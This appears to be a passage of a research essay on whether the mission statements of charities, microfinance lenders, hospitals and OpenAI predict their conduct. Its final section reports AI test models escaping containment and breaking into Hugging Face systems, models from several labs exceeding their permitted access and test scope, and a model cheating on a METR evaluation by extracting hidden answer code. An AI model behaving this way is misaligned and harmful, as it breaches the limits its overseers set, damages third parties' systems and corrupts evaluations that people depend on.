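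The researcher had worked at Marshall Legacy for five years, which gave him good access but also created a risk of bias. To limit this, he wrote down his own recollections first and relied on them only where documents or other people confirmed them. He also chose the charity because it had changed so little, so the wording of its mission may have been easier to match to its work than that of an organization in upheaval.

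### New conduct under an old statement

Berlan's dissertation opens with the opposite case, in which a charity's work changed but the text of its mission statement "remained unchanged." Within a year of creating a post to oversee its programs, the charity had moved from scattered, one-time projects to long-term work in particular communities.

The charity was Water For People, which supports water and sanitation in poor countries. Until 2006 its donors and volunteers often chose where it built wells and water systems. One staff member recalled that it claimed to work in 44 countries, and another said more than 100. In January 2006 it hired Ned Breslin from WaterAid, a similar British organization, as its first director of international programs. He and the program staff concentrated the work in five countries and began returning to old sites to check whether the water still ran.

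The opening anecdote slightly overstates the case. Berlan's own chapter on Water For People shows that the mission statement did change a little in 2006. The 2005 version referred to supporting "sustainable" water projects, and the new one referred to "locally sustainable" water resources. An attentive reader might have seen a hint in the added word, but could hardly have deduced that the charity was about to leave dozens of countries. Two years later, the charity removed the word "health" from the phrase "health and hygiene education," and the case study doesn't link that edit to any change in its work. The size of an edit was therefore a poor guide to how much the charity's work was changing.

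Berlan explains such cases by distinguishing the published statement from what he calls the "dominant mission conception," the shared understanding inside a charity of what its mission requires. This conception is more specific than the statement and lasts longer than any one strategic plan. In 2005, Water For People took helping people get clean water to mean paying for construction. A few years later, it took the same general sentence to mean staying in a district until everyone there had a supply that would last.

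The evidence for these shared understandings comes mainly from interviews with insiders after the changes had succeeded, and people may remember more agreement than there was. Even so, a charity can completely change its methods while keeping the same broad mission statement, so unchanged wording is weak evidence of unchanged conduct. In 2006, an outsider would have learned far more from the new post and the shrinking list of countries than from the mission statement.

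### The 2025 edits on race and equity

In ordinary years, then, government money did not seem to make charities reword their missions, but direct political pressure can. Early in 2025, President Donald Trump ordered his administration to root out what it considered illegal diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) efforts, which exposed organizations to investigations and funding cuts. That December, Ellis Simani of ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, reported that more than 1,000 charities had removed or played down language about race, inequity and disadvantaged groups in the mission statements on their tax returns.

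ProPublica compared electronic returns filed in 2025 with those for the previous fiscal year, relying mainly on Part III of Form 990 and using the first-page summary as a check. It searched for about 20 terms that had disappeared, such as "underserved," "disadvantaged" and "people of color," and used AI to flag subtler edits. Reporters then read both versions and excluded charities that had dropped a term but kept a clear commitment to diversity and inclusion. About three-quarters of the edits removed at least one listed term.

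Some charities stopped naming the groups they had set out to help. CodePath, which trains computing students, deleted its references to Black, Latino and Indigenous students but kept "first-generation and low-income." Others removed any suggestion of past injustice. AI4ALL, for example, dropped the phrase "historically excluded talent." America On Tech cut a long statement about the racial wealth gap and students of color down to a sentence about preparing technology leaders from "underestimated communities." UNICEF USA made a smaller edit, changing its goal from a more equitable world for every child to a better one.

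ProPublica doesn't say how many returns it compared, so the total can't be turned into a rate. It also doesn't say how many charities drop such terms in a normal year, and three charities told reporters they had made their edits before the 2024 election as part of routine planning. Levey's *Concerns Spur Foundation Website Changes* does give a rate for foundations. It describes an April 2025 review of 773 large foundations' home pages, which found that about one in 12 had recently changed its language, apparently in anticipation of federal criticism.

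Dependence on federal money explains only some of the edits. About a sixth of the charities had spent more than $750,000 in federal funds the previous year, but about half reported no government funding. A charity without federal grants may still fear an investigation or have nervous private donors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Retreating From Race* (2026) reports that some grant makers were urging nonprofits to leave references to race out of their applications.

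Little is known about whether the charities' programs changed. ProPublica did not test this, and the returns it used could not have shown it conclusively. A return filed in 2025 usually covers a fiscal year that began in 2024, so its mission statement may be months newer than the accounts in the same return. The next returns will be more useful, especially for comparing charities that edited their missions with similar ones that did not. BrightSpark Early Learning Services, for instance, kept the word "anti-racist" in its mission statement although more than a quarter of its revenue came from federal grants.

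Several organizations said that nothing important had changed. The American Athletic Conference, a college sports league that dropped "diversity" and "equity" but kept "inclusion," called its edit "simply a change in words." The head of Galt Foundation, which finds jobs for people with disabilities, described its edit as a business decision that did not change the actual mission. These assurances may be true, but they are weak evidence, because a charity that wants to reassure both the government and its own supporters has a reason to change the text and to say that the change means nothing. Nearly all of the hundreds of charities that reporters contacted declined to discuss their edits in depth.

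The National Association of Community Health Centers distinguished the mission on its tax return from its real one. The return used to refer to "all medically underserved populations" and now uses "patient-centered for all." Read literally, the revision changes whom the organization exists to serve, but the association told ProPublica that its mission of supporting health centers that serve those populations had not changed and would not. If some organizations enter text in Part III that differs from their actual mission, even that part of the form is weaker evidence of what a board has endorsed than its instructions suggest.

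Some lawyers recommend this kind of separation. Gene Takagi, whose firm advises nonprofits, suggested that charities could reduce their risk by removing DEI terms from public documents such as Form 990 while reaffirming their commitment in direct messages to supporters and funders. A charity that followed this advice would be deliberately decoupling its statement from its work, so an outsider could learn about its legal worries from the edit but not about its programs.

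A few organizations changed more than the mission statements on their tax returns. Teach for America, which places recent graduates in schools serving low-income students, removed the DEI section of its website and retitled its head of diversity, equity and inclusiveness "chief of experience and belonging." The National Council on Aging took down its "Equity Promise" page. These steps suggest that the retreat went beyond those statements. But titles and web pages are also wording, and ProPublica does not report whether the retitled executive's duties changed.

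The clearest change in conduct that ProPublica describes resulted from a funding freeze, not a revised mission. The Center for Workforce Inclusion, which helps older people find work, deleted a commitment to "especially" help low-income and disadvantaged adults and then renamed itself CWI Works. The White House still called it a "leftist, DEI-promoting" entity when it proposed cutting the employment program that paid for much of its work. After the administration froze that funding, CWI and other grant recipients had to furlough tens of thousands of older job seekers. A researcher who matched mission edits to later cuts in services would count CWI as a case where the two occurred together. But political pressure led to both, and the new wording did not indicate that job seekers would lose their places.

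## Microfinance: social missions, lending practice and conversion to companies

Microfinance lenders make small loans to people whom ordinary banks turn away, and some also hold their savings. They are hybrids because they pursue a social purpose and charge interest to help pay for it. The two aims can conflict because twenty loans of $100 take far more staff time than one loan of $2,000, so a lender can usually improve its finances by lending to richer clients.

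Microfinance lenders are easier to check from outside than most hybrids. Poor people tend to borrow small amounts, so a low average loan per borrower suggests that a lender's clients are poor. The shares of borrowers who are women and who live in rural areas show whether the lender reaches two other groups that many lenders aim to serve. Specialist rating agencies visit lenders and collect figures like these, so researchers can use this data instead of asking managers about their own work.

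Average loan size is still only a proxy for clients' poverty. It rises when a lender takes on better-off clients, but Mersland and Strøm (2010) point out in *Microfinance mission drift?* that it also rises when existing clients do well and borrow more. A seamstress who borrowed $100 for one sewing machine may come back for $400 to buy several, which raises the average even though the lender is still serving the same client.

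### Lenders' stated missions and the clients they serve

Mersland, Nyarko and Szafarz (2019) compared lenders' practices with their mission statements in *Do social enterprises walk the talk?* They collected data on 199 lenders by hand and looked for three social purposes in the mission statements, each of which could include more than one. Steele, who summarized the study for a microfinance news service, reports that the lenders came from 59 low- and middle-income countries and lists the measures used for each purpose.

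| Stated mission | What the researchers measured | What would fit the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing poverty | Average loan relative to national income per person; number of borrowers; use of group lending | Smaller loans, more borrowers, more group lending |
| Empowering women | Share of clients who are women | A higher share |
| Reaching rural areas | Share of clients who are rural | A higher share |

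Loan size has to be compared with local income. A $300 loan is 50% of average annual income where that income is $600, but 5% where it is $6,000. Group lending, in which borrowers vouch for one another instead of pledging property, is associated with poorer clients. In Mersland and Strøm's data, the average loan, adjusted for local prices, was $177 through village groups, $401 through solidarity groups and $1,134 to individuals.

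Mersland and colleagues found that microfinance lenders' practices were strongly consistent with their stated missions. They concluded that drift from those missions was "no serious concern" and recommended using mission statements to evaluate social enterprises.

This was a harder test than the one on Minneapolis–St. Paul charities, which used broad fields, because microfinance lenders all do roughly the same work and the wording has to distinguish between them. But the result applies to groups of lenders, not to each one. Lenders that mention rural clients can have significantly more of them on average, even if some of those lenders have few.

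Omissions from a mission statement are also hard to interpret. In *Do Microfinance Institutions “Walk the Talk”?*, Mersland was surprised that only a fifth of the lenders mentioned a focus on women. About 44% of the 379 lenders in the 2010 study had an explicit policy of targeting women. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that many lenders set out to serve women without saying so in their missions. An observer can reasonably expect a lender that mentions women to serve many of them, but shouldn't conclude that other lenders serve few.

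### Missions that change along with the lending

Steele notes that the study measures drift from a lender's published mission, not its original one. Armendáriz and Szafarz, in a chapter of the *Handbook of Microfinance*, also start from the mission that a lender advertises. With this baseline, researchers avoid faulting a lender for abandoning a purpose it never had, but they miss drift if the board has rewritten the mission to match it.

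Such a lender can even make mission statements in general look more reliable. Suppose it set out to reduce rural poverty but now lends mostly to urban shopkeepers, who borrow $3,000 each, and the board changes the mission to "helping small businesses grow." Its large loans now widen the gap in average loan size between lenders whose missions don't mention poverty and those whose missions do.

This could happen often enough to matter. The US charities in Berlan's study revised their missions substantively about 7% of the time from one return to the next. If lenders did the same, and each year's chance were independent, about half would make at least one substantive revision in ten years. Many of those revisions would have nothing to do with richer clients, but data from a single point in time can't show which ones did.

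The 2019 study is evidence against one kind of drift, in which many lenders move to richer clients but keep their old mission statements. If that had happened, lenders with poverty missions would have looked much like the rest. The study doesn't show whether a lender's mission statement predicts its later lending.

### Loan sizes over time

Mersland and Strøm used ratings of 379 microfinance lenders in 74 countries. The ratings covered 1998 to 2008, usually with about four years of data for each lender. They assumed that every lender's original mission was to serve the poor, and measured drift from that rather than from the lenders' mission statements.

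The average loan was 2.2% smaller in 2007 than in 1999. Average income per person in developing countries nearly doubled between 1998 and 2008, so loans became much smaller relative to incomes. Lenders as a whole did not shift toward individual loans or urban clients. Mersland and Strøm found no evidence of drift in the industry.

By contrast, the share of lenders in Mersland and Strøm's sample with a policy of targeting women fell by 35% between 2001 and 2007. This doesn't show that any lender dropped its policy, because Mersland and Strøm treated each lender's policy as fixed for all the years it was in the data. The fall must therefore come from different lenders entering the sample in different years.

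The same problem weakens the evidence that average loan size stayed flat. If lenders with small loans tended to get their ratings later, the overall average could stay flat while each lender's loans grew. One of Mersland and Strøm's three statistical models is based on year-to-year changes within each lender, and in that model loans grew with the lender's age after allowing for profits and costs.

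Rapid growth could also hide a lender's shift toward much larger loans for its established clients, because new borrowers usually start with small loans that pull the average down. The number of borrowers in this sample grew by an average of 44% a year. Mersland and Strøm suggest the average loan to new customers as an alternative measure.

In all three models, lenders with higher operating costs per borrower made larger loans. In two of them, so did lenders with higher profit per borrower. In the model that allows a direct comparison, a rise of one standard deviation in costs went with a rise of 0.85 standard deviations in average loan size, compared with 0.54 for profit.

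The link with costs makes sense. If it costs $40 to approve and collect a loan, the lender must earn 40% on a $100 loan to cover that expense, but only 4% on a $1,000 loan. An inefficient lender will therefore struggle to serve poor people, even if it sincerely wants to. Larger loans may also raise the cost per borrower, because staff check them more carefully. Mersland and Strøm tried to correct for this reverse effect, but they admit that some of the country data behind the correction were weak. Still, the cost per borrower gives an outsider some information about a lender's likely clients that a mission statement ordinarily doesn't contain.

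### Charities that became companies

An industry average can hide what happens at the minority of lenders that change the most. In 1992 the Bolivian charity PRODEM became BancoSol, a bank with shareholders, and other charities followed. By 2010 converted lenders served almost a quarter of the world's microfinance borrowers, according to *From NGOs to banks* (D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues, 2016).

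Converting a microfinance charity into a company takes much more effort than rewriting its mission statement. K-Rep, once the largest microfinance lender in Kenya, decided to convert in 1994 and obtained its banking license in 1999. A charity has no owners, but after conversion the lender has shareholders who can demand a return. It usually also comes under a banking regulator, can get commercial loans more easily and is allowed to take deposits. All of this gives an observer reason to expect the lender to act differently, even if its mission statement stays the same.

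D'Espallier and colleagues studied 66 lenders that converted from charities to companies, using data from 1993 to 2011. To estimate the effect on interest rates and costs, they used the lenders' years as charities to predict what would have happened without conversion. The predictions accounted for each lender's size, age and number of borrowers, as well as national income and general trends. They treated the difference between the actual and predicted figures as the effect of conversion.

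| Average for the converted lenders | Before | After | Change attributed to conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from loans, as a share of loans (a proxy for interest rates) | 39.5% | 33.6% | Down 3.9 points |
| Operating costs, as a share of loans | 31.1% | 21.8% | Down 1.1 points |
| Average loan | $566 | $1,368 | No estimate |
| Number of depositors | 8,241 | 53,117 | No estimate |

Borrowers paid lower interest rates, which critics of commercial microfinance would not have expected. However, the estimates in the last column depend heavily on the model's predictions. The model predicted a steep rise in the cost of borrowed funds, but the lenders' actual average barely changed. D'Espallier and colleagues therefore found funding costs 4.4 points below the prediction.

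The figures compare loan sizes before and after conversion without a control group, but the timing of the increase makes them more persuasive. Loans grew modestly in the years before conversion, then jumped in the year of conversion and the year after. A slow trend across the industry would not produce that pattern, and Mersland and Strøm found no upward trend.

It is less clear who received the larger loans. Suppose a lender has 1,000 poor borrowers who owe $500 each. After converting, it keeps them all and adds 500 shop owners who owe $3,000 each. The average loan rises from $500 to $1,333, though no poor borrower has lost a loan. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Mersland, who worked on the conversion study, said the larger loans might mean a move upmarket. They might also mean that a better-funded lender could now lend the same customers as much as they needed.

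Evidence on women clients points more clearly toward a change of focus. In a 2008 study for Women's World Banking, which was worried about mission drift in converted lenders, Frank compared 25 of them with 25 similar lenders that had not converted. MicroCapital reports that women fell from 88% to 60% of the converted lenders' clients over five years. The number of women may not have fallen, though, because the converted lenders were expanding. A lender with that drop in share would still have gained women clients if its total clientele grew by more than 47%.

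Other researchers have found similar patterns using comparison groups. D'Espallier and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Chahine and Tannir, who matched 68 converted lenders with 68 others and found that the converted ones had more borrowers and larger loans. Wagenaar found in 2014 that converted lenders made larger loans and served a smaller share of women. But Fernando had earlier analyzed 39 conversions and concluded that the lenders had not lost sight of their mission.

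It is more useful to know that a lender has just changed its legal form than to know its current form. Many shareholder-owned lenders were never charities, and when Mersland and Strøm compared 68 shareholder-owned lenders with 132 charities in 2008, they found that the charities were no more socially oriented.

Zhao (2014), in *Mission Drift in Microfinance*, sorted 1,455 lenders in 98 countries into four types: self-sustaining, drifting, subsidized and failing. Legal form and national setting together helped to predict a lender's type. In Bangladesh, for example, licensed lenders cut their effective interest rate from about 36% to 27% because the regulator imposed a ceiling, not because they had new owners. The effects of regulation and ownership are also hard to separate in D'Espallier and colleagues' study, since all but five of their 66 lenders were regulated.

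None of these studies directly compares how well conversion and a reworded mission predict whom a lender will serve. The evidence is better for conversion, because several studies link it to larger loans afterward, while the study of mission statements did not examine rewording. Conversion still isn't an ideal early warning, because lenders' income from interest and their return on assets both began to fall about three years before the legal date of conversion, presumably while they were preparing for it.

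### US hospitals that became for-profit

Hospitals are a useful comparison because researchers can observe both whom they treat and how well. When the for-profit company Vanguard bought the Detroit Medical Center in 2010, local people worried about uninsured patients, because the hospital provided more charity care than any other institution in Michigan. The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* describes a 2014 study of such worries by Joynt, Orav and Jha. They matched hospitals that became for-profit with others of similar size and teaching status in the same local market, then compared how the two groups changed.

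The study covered 237 hospitals that converted between 2003 and 2010 and 631 that did not, according to Healio (2014). Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converting hospitals and by 0.4 at the others. The difference of 1.8 points has a 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 3.1, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the converting hospitals started with lower margins, so some might have recovered without new owners.

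Joynt and colleagues found no meaningful difference in death rates or in how often hospitals followed recommended treatment. The number of patients and the shares who were poor, disabled or from minority groups didn't change measurably either. Jha said in the Harvard Gazette's *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014) that anyone trying to improve hospital care would find for-profit status "a distraction."

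That is reasonable advice about the quality of care, but the study had no reliable measure of charity care, the part of a charitable mission that costs a hospital the most. All the patients in the data had Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, so the hospitals were paid for treating them. A company that cares only about profit can still accept poor patients if the government pays their bills, so its willingness to treat uninsured patients is more revealing. Joynt and colleagues said they could not rule out a decrease in charity care.

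Results also vary by period and industry. Most studies of hospital conversions in the 1990s found higher margins and death rates. Joynt and colleagues note that those conversions preceded national programs to monitor hospital quality, which may explain why their own results were better. US and Swedish studies reviewed in *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* found that nursing homes that became for-profit later declined on some measures of quality. Homes that became nonprofit generally improved both before and after the change. Because the improvement began before the legal change, something else, such as better management, may be responsible for at least part of it.

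### How boards permit or prevent drift

One possible reason for these mixed results is that legal form determines only part of how an organization is run. Ebrahim and colleagues argue that accountability is a problem in hybrid organizations because managers must answer for social and financial results at once, and to several groups with different interests.

These problems could cause a lender to drift from its original purpose without anyone intending it. Its directors can see its profit every month, but they may wait years to learn whether its clients are less poor, and then disagree about how to measure poverty. Investors can withhold money or vote out directors, while a farmer the lender turns away can do neither. Each decision to approve a few more large loans will look sensible, but after ten years the lender may be serving different clients.

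New legal forms for hybrids, such as Delaware's public benefit corporation, only partly solve this, because the intended beneficiaries still can't sue. Ebrahim and colleagues give governing boards a central role, since boards have to set priorities when the two aims conflict and align the competing interests.

A board needs to watch for different things in different types of hybrid. Ebrahim and colleagues distinguish "differentiated" hybrids, which have separate commercial and social activities, from "integrated" hybrids, which pursue both goals through a single activity (as explained in Wolf and Mair, 2019). A charity that runs a café to pay for free art classes is differentiated. If it drifts, money and staff will move from the classes to the café, and the board will be able to see this in the budget.

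Most microfinance lenders are integrated, since the same loan earns interest and serves a poor client. If such a lender drifts from its mission, its budget may look the same, with every dollar still going to loans, so the board has to look at who is borrowing. It could, for instance, set a minimum share of women and a maximum average loan for new clients, and review both whenever it reviews profit. TriplePundit similarly wrote, in an article on the researchers' work, that monitoring social results can help directors protect a mission while the organization earns money. A charity that converts can also keep shares in the new company, which gives it a vote on such lending rules.

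In *An Integrative Model of Hybrid Governance*, Pache, Battilana and Spencer (2023) studied eight French enterprises that bring people into work to learn how boards help sustain hybrids. Enterprises whose directors and top managers together represented both social and commercial outlooks were more likely to keep their attention on both goals, but also more likely to suffer governance crises. It helped when enterprises worked to bring directors from different backgrounds closer together and to improve communication between the board and senior managers.

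An interview in CoBS Insights' *The Tightrope of Hybridity* (2025) gives OpenAI's board as an example of such a mixed board, on which directors aligned with the social goal came to feel that the company was too focused on money. Eight enterprises are too few to show how often mixed boards reach a crisis. But the French cases suggest that outsiders should be careful about treating a public quarrel among directors as a sign that an organization has abandoned its original purpose, since directors would have less reason to quarrel if none of them still defended that purpose.

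## OpenAI: the mission sentence on its tax filings

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, consists of a charity and a business that the charity controls. The charity has filed a Form 990 (*Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*) for every year since 2016, so outsiders can track changes in its mission statement, as Berlan did for internationally active charities. In the return for 2024, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed on November 17, 2025, the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity." OpenAI uses AGI to mean highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people can. In the return for 2023, OpenAI had promised AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." The 2024 statement omits both "safely" and the phrase about financial return.

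### Nine returns, six wordings

In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) extracted the mission text from all nine tax filings. The phrase about financial return appears in every one before 2024.

| Return for | Main change | Words about safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | Original text: advance "digital intelligence," help the world build safe AI, share plans openly | "safe AI technology" |
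| 2018 and 2019 | Drops the wish to build AI within a larger community and share plans openly | "safe AI technology" |
| 2020 | Shortens "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" | "safe AI technology" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will build and deploy the technology itself | "safe AI technology" |
| 2022 and 2023 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" | "safely" and "safe AI technology" |
| 2024 | Replaces the whole text with the sentence about AGI | None |

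Gioino (2026) wrote in Fortune, in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, that every previous filing had contained "safely." But in the article's own list of wordings, the word appears only in the returns for 2022 and 2023. Every earlier return did contain "safe," so the 2024 edit removed the last reference to safety from the mission text. The headline's count is also one too high, because six wordings make five changes.

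Few people seem to have taken it as good news about OpenAI's conduct when the company added "safely" to its mission sentence. Anyone who takes the word's removal as a warning should have been at least somewhat reassured when it was added.

The 2024 return still uses the word "safely" outside the new mission sentence. On the same page, OpenAI explains why it formed a safety committee and refers to building AI that "safely benefits humanity."

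### The case that the edit marks a shift toward profit

Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability, argues that the deletions "explicitly signal" that OpenAI now puts profits ahead of the safety of its products. He connects them to pressure from investors. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it converted to a more traditional for-profit business. It restructured in October 2025, and two months later the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment. Ebrahim also cites lawsuits accusing OpenAI of wrongful death and psychological manipulation, and a report by the news outlet Platformer that the company had disbanded its "mission alignment" team.

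He also argues that it will be hard to hold the charity's and the company's boards accountable for safety if neither organization's mission mentions it. When he wrote, all but one of the charity's directors also sat on the company's board, so the directors were largely overseeing themselves.

The evidence about money is strong, but Ebrahim mistakenly infers from the charity's 26% stake that its board gave up nearly three-quarters of its control. Ownership and control are separate here, because a special class of stock gives the charity the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Other shareholders have some power to remove them. Removal takes a two-thirds vote and can affect no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring.

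### A sentence OpenAI had used since 2018

The new sentence repeats, almost word for word, the mission in the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018. OpenAI (2024) used the same wording in December 2024, when it explained why it wanted to restructure. Its lawyers used it again in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general sent six months before Altman signed the return.

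OpenAI had also added the sentence to the charity's legal purpose. The 2015 certificate of incorporation, attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), gave the purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology that would benefit the public, and did not mention safety. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed the restructuring, quotes a later version of the articles that contains the words about AGI and all of humanity. This evidence suggests that OpenAI replaced the wording on its tax return with wording it already used elsewhere. Berlan suspected that some charities did the same in 2008, when the IRS moved the mission to the front page.

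The match between the texts doesn't explain the timing, however. OpenAI changed the mission text in four returns after it adopted the Charter, and each time the wording still differed from the Charter's. One of those changes added "safely." The restructuring is the most likely reason for the 2025 change. Terms agreed that October required the company's mission to be identical to the one in the charity's certificate. The return Altman signed three weeks later already uses the charity's new name, OpenAI Foundation, and anyone preparing it would have had good reason to make the documents agree.

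OpenAI's lawyers could also reasonably have wanted to remove the statement that it was "unconstrained" by financial return because critics were using it against their client. In January 2024 the advocacy group Public Citizen (2024) quoted that phrase from the charity's California registration in a letter urging the state's attorney general to investigate whether to seek the charity's dissolution.

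The tax return matches only the opening sentence of the Charter. The Charter's next sentence commits OpenAI to trying to build "safe and beneficial AGI," and a whole section concerns long-term safety. Not For Private Gain also quotes the operating agreement of OpenAI's former business, which bound it to a mission of ensuring that "safe artificial general intelligence" is developed and benefits everyone. So "safe" did disappear from one binding statement of the mission, though the attorneys general obtained separate rules on safety.

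### What happened before and after the edit

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI publishes its Charter with the AGI mission sentence |
| 2019 | The charity creates a business whose investors can earn capped profits |
| May 2024 | The charity's board forms a Safety and Security Committee |
| Late 2024 | Investors provide $6.6 billion on condition that OpenAI restructures |
| December 27, 2024 | OpenAI publicly makes its case for a new structure |
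| May 5, 2025 | OpenAI announces that the charity will keep control of the business |
| October 27–28, 2025 | The attorneys general set their terms and OpenAI completes the restructuring |
| November 17, 2025 | Altman signs the return with the new mission sentence |
| By February 2026 | OpenAI disbands its mission alignment team, according to Platformer |
| July 2026 | The head of safety systems announces his departure |

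OpenAI's wording about financial return changed years after its conduct did. OpenAI has had profit-seeking investors since 2019, and Microsoft alone had put in more than $13 billion by 2024. Yet the charity still described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" in its tax filings for 2019 to 2023. A reader who relied on that phrase would have had a poor idea of how OpenAI paid for its work.

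The phrase still had some basis in OpenAI's legal structure until October 2025. Not For Private Gain compares the old and new structures and shows that the mission used to take priority over profit in all of the business's decisions, but now does so only in decisions about safety and security. OpenAI also removed the caps on investors' profits, and the charity lost its right to govern any future AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. All of this was public before Altman signed the return, so an observer who had followed the restructuring learned almost nothing new about OpenAI's finances from the edit.

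The removal of "safely" is harder to match with a change in conduct. It came three weeks after OpenAI accepted binding terms on safety, the opposite of what one would expect if the deletion reflected a decision to care less about safety. The mission alignment team apparently closed later, so the wording may have changed before the conduct did. But closing one team doesn't show how many people still worked on safety or what they could stop. The head of safety systems left about eight months after the edit, but a departure alone doesn't show a company's priorities.

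Form 990 normally helps researchers compare a charity's mission statement with its conduct, because it also reports spending. OpenAI's charity increased its grants from $2.6 million in 2023 to $7.6 million in 2024, and some went to research on AI safety and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). But nearly all of OpenAI's work takes place in the business, and the charity's return doesn't show how much the business spends on safety. This makes the comparison harder than it would be for a food bank.

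### The legal force of the mission

Willison notes that the IRS can use the mission on a tax return when it judges whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption. The return therefore has some legal weight, but changing the mission there doesn't amend the charity's purpose. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the charity's mission is the one stated in its certificate of incorporation.

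The memorandum also gives the mission more force on safety than the deleted adverb had. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The charity's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and the committee's chair can't sit on the company's board. The company needs the charity's written approval to change its mission, and the charity must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting. The company must also publish an annual report on its progress toward the mission.

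California's attorney general can take disputes over these terms to a court in San Francisco. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI. An official who could take OpenAI to court already reads safety into the mission, which weakens Ebrahim's argument that omitting safety from the sentence will make the boards hard to hold accountable.

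The terms still have gaps. OpenAI has not published a definition of "safety and security," and the committee's powers depend partly on an unpublished board resolution from September 2024. On matters other than safety and security, such as lobbying, the company's directors can weigh shareholders' interests against the mission. The company must use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, but its certificate doesn't contain them. This omission weakens commitments such as the promise to assist a rival that is close to AGI.

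The charity's legal powers also matter only if it uses them. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), a critic named Weissman called the charity's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

Some evidence emerged in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, a former director and early donor. One issue was whether his donations had created a charitable trust, which would restrict how OpenAI could use its assets. OpenAI's lawyers denied that it had breached any such trust. In April 2025 California's attorney general refused to let Musk sue on the state's behalf. The case was at trial in federal court in May 2026.

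Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said management had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), which reports the testimony, calls this encouraging but notes that outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed or why. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the charity as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety," although the charity's safety committee can block the company's releases.

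The attorney general's powers under the memorandum don't depend on Musk's claims. The memorandum doesn't affect either party's rights in other lawsuits, and it ends only if both parties agree in writing.

### Conduct since the edit

The most serious evidence of poor safety practice since the edit came on July 21, 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their restricted environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Roughly 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

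OpenAI's decisions are better evidence of its priorities than the agents' behavior is. Not For Private Gain's account, which draws on the company's published reports, describes several chances to stop the tests. On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required." The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI fixed it and resumed testing three days later. The automated monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with its duty to consider only the mission on safety matters. It opposed the restructuring, but its rating is cautious given these facts.

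The incident does not confirm that deleting "safely" predicted worse conduct. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious. More capable agents and weak test environments could cause such incidents even at a company that had never edited its mission. In August OpenAI disclosed that its models and another lab's had also gone beyond the permitted scope of a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

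Outside testers had found warning signs a month before the disclosure. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post, and their decision to let this unflattering result appear is slight evidence of the company's openness.

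In August 2026, OpenAI also paused many training and testing jobs until they met stricter security requirements, because it thought its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. Slowing its own work was a much greater sacrifice than writing a sentence, and the pause is evidence that safety concerns could interrupt commercial work. But it came after the Hugging Face attack, when a company worried only about lawsuits and regulators might have done the same.

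OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced that four outside organizations would examine its safety work from inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Under the terms, Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

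Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September 12 pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Critics could identify the shortfall within weeks because the pledge was specific, whereas people can argue indefinitely about whether a product "safely benefits humanity."

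OpenAI never stopped using the language of safety in other texts, so its tax return alone is an incomplete record of what it says about its aims. In April, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out new company principles, which heise online interpreted as a shift of attention from a future AGI to present-day questions of power. In June, OpenAI placed its mission sentence directly after a statement that powerful systems must remain "safe, aligned with human intent, and subject to human control."

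On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people, and proposed that developers show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each successive level of capability. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed this as a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits."

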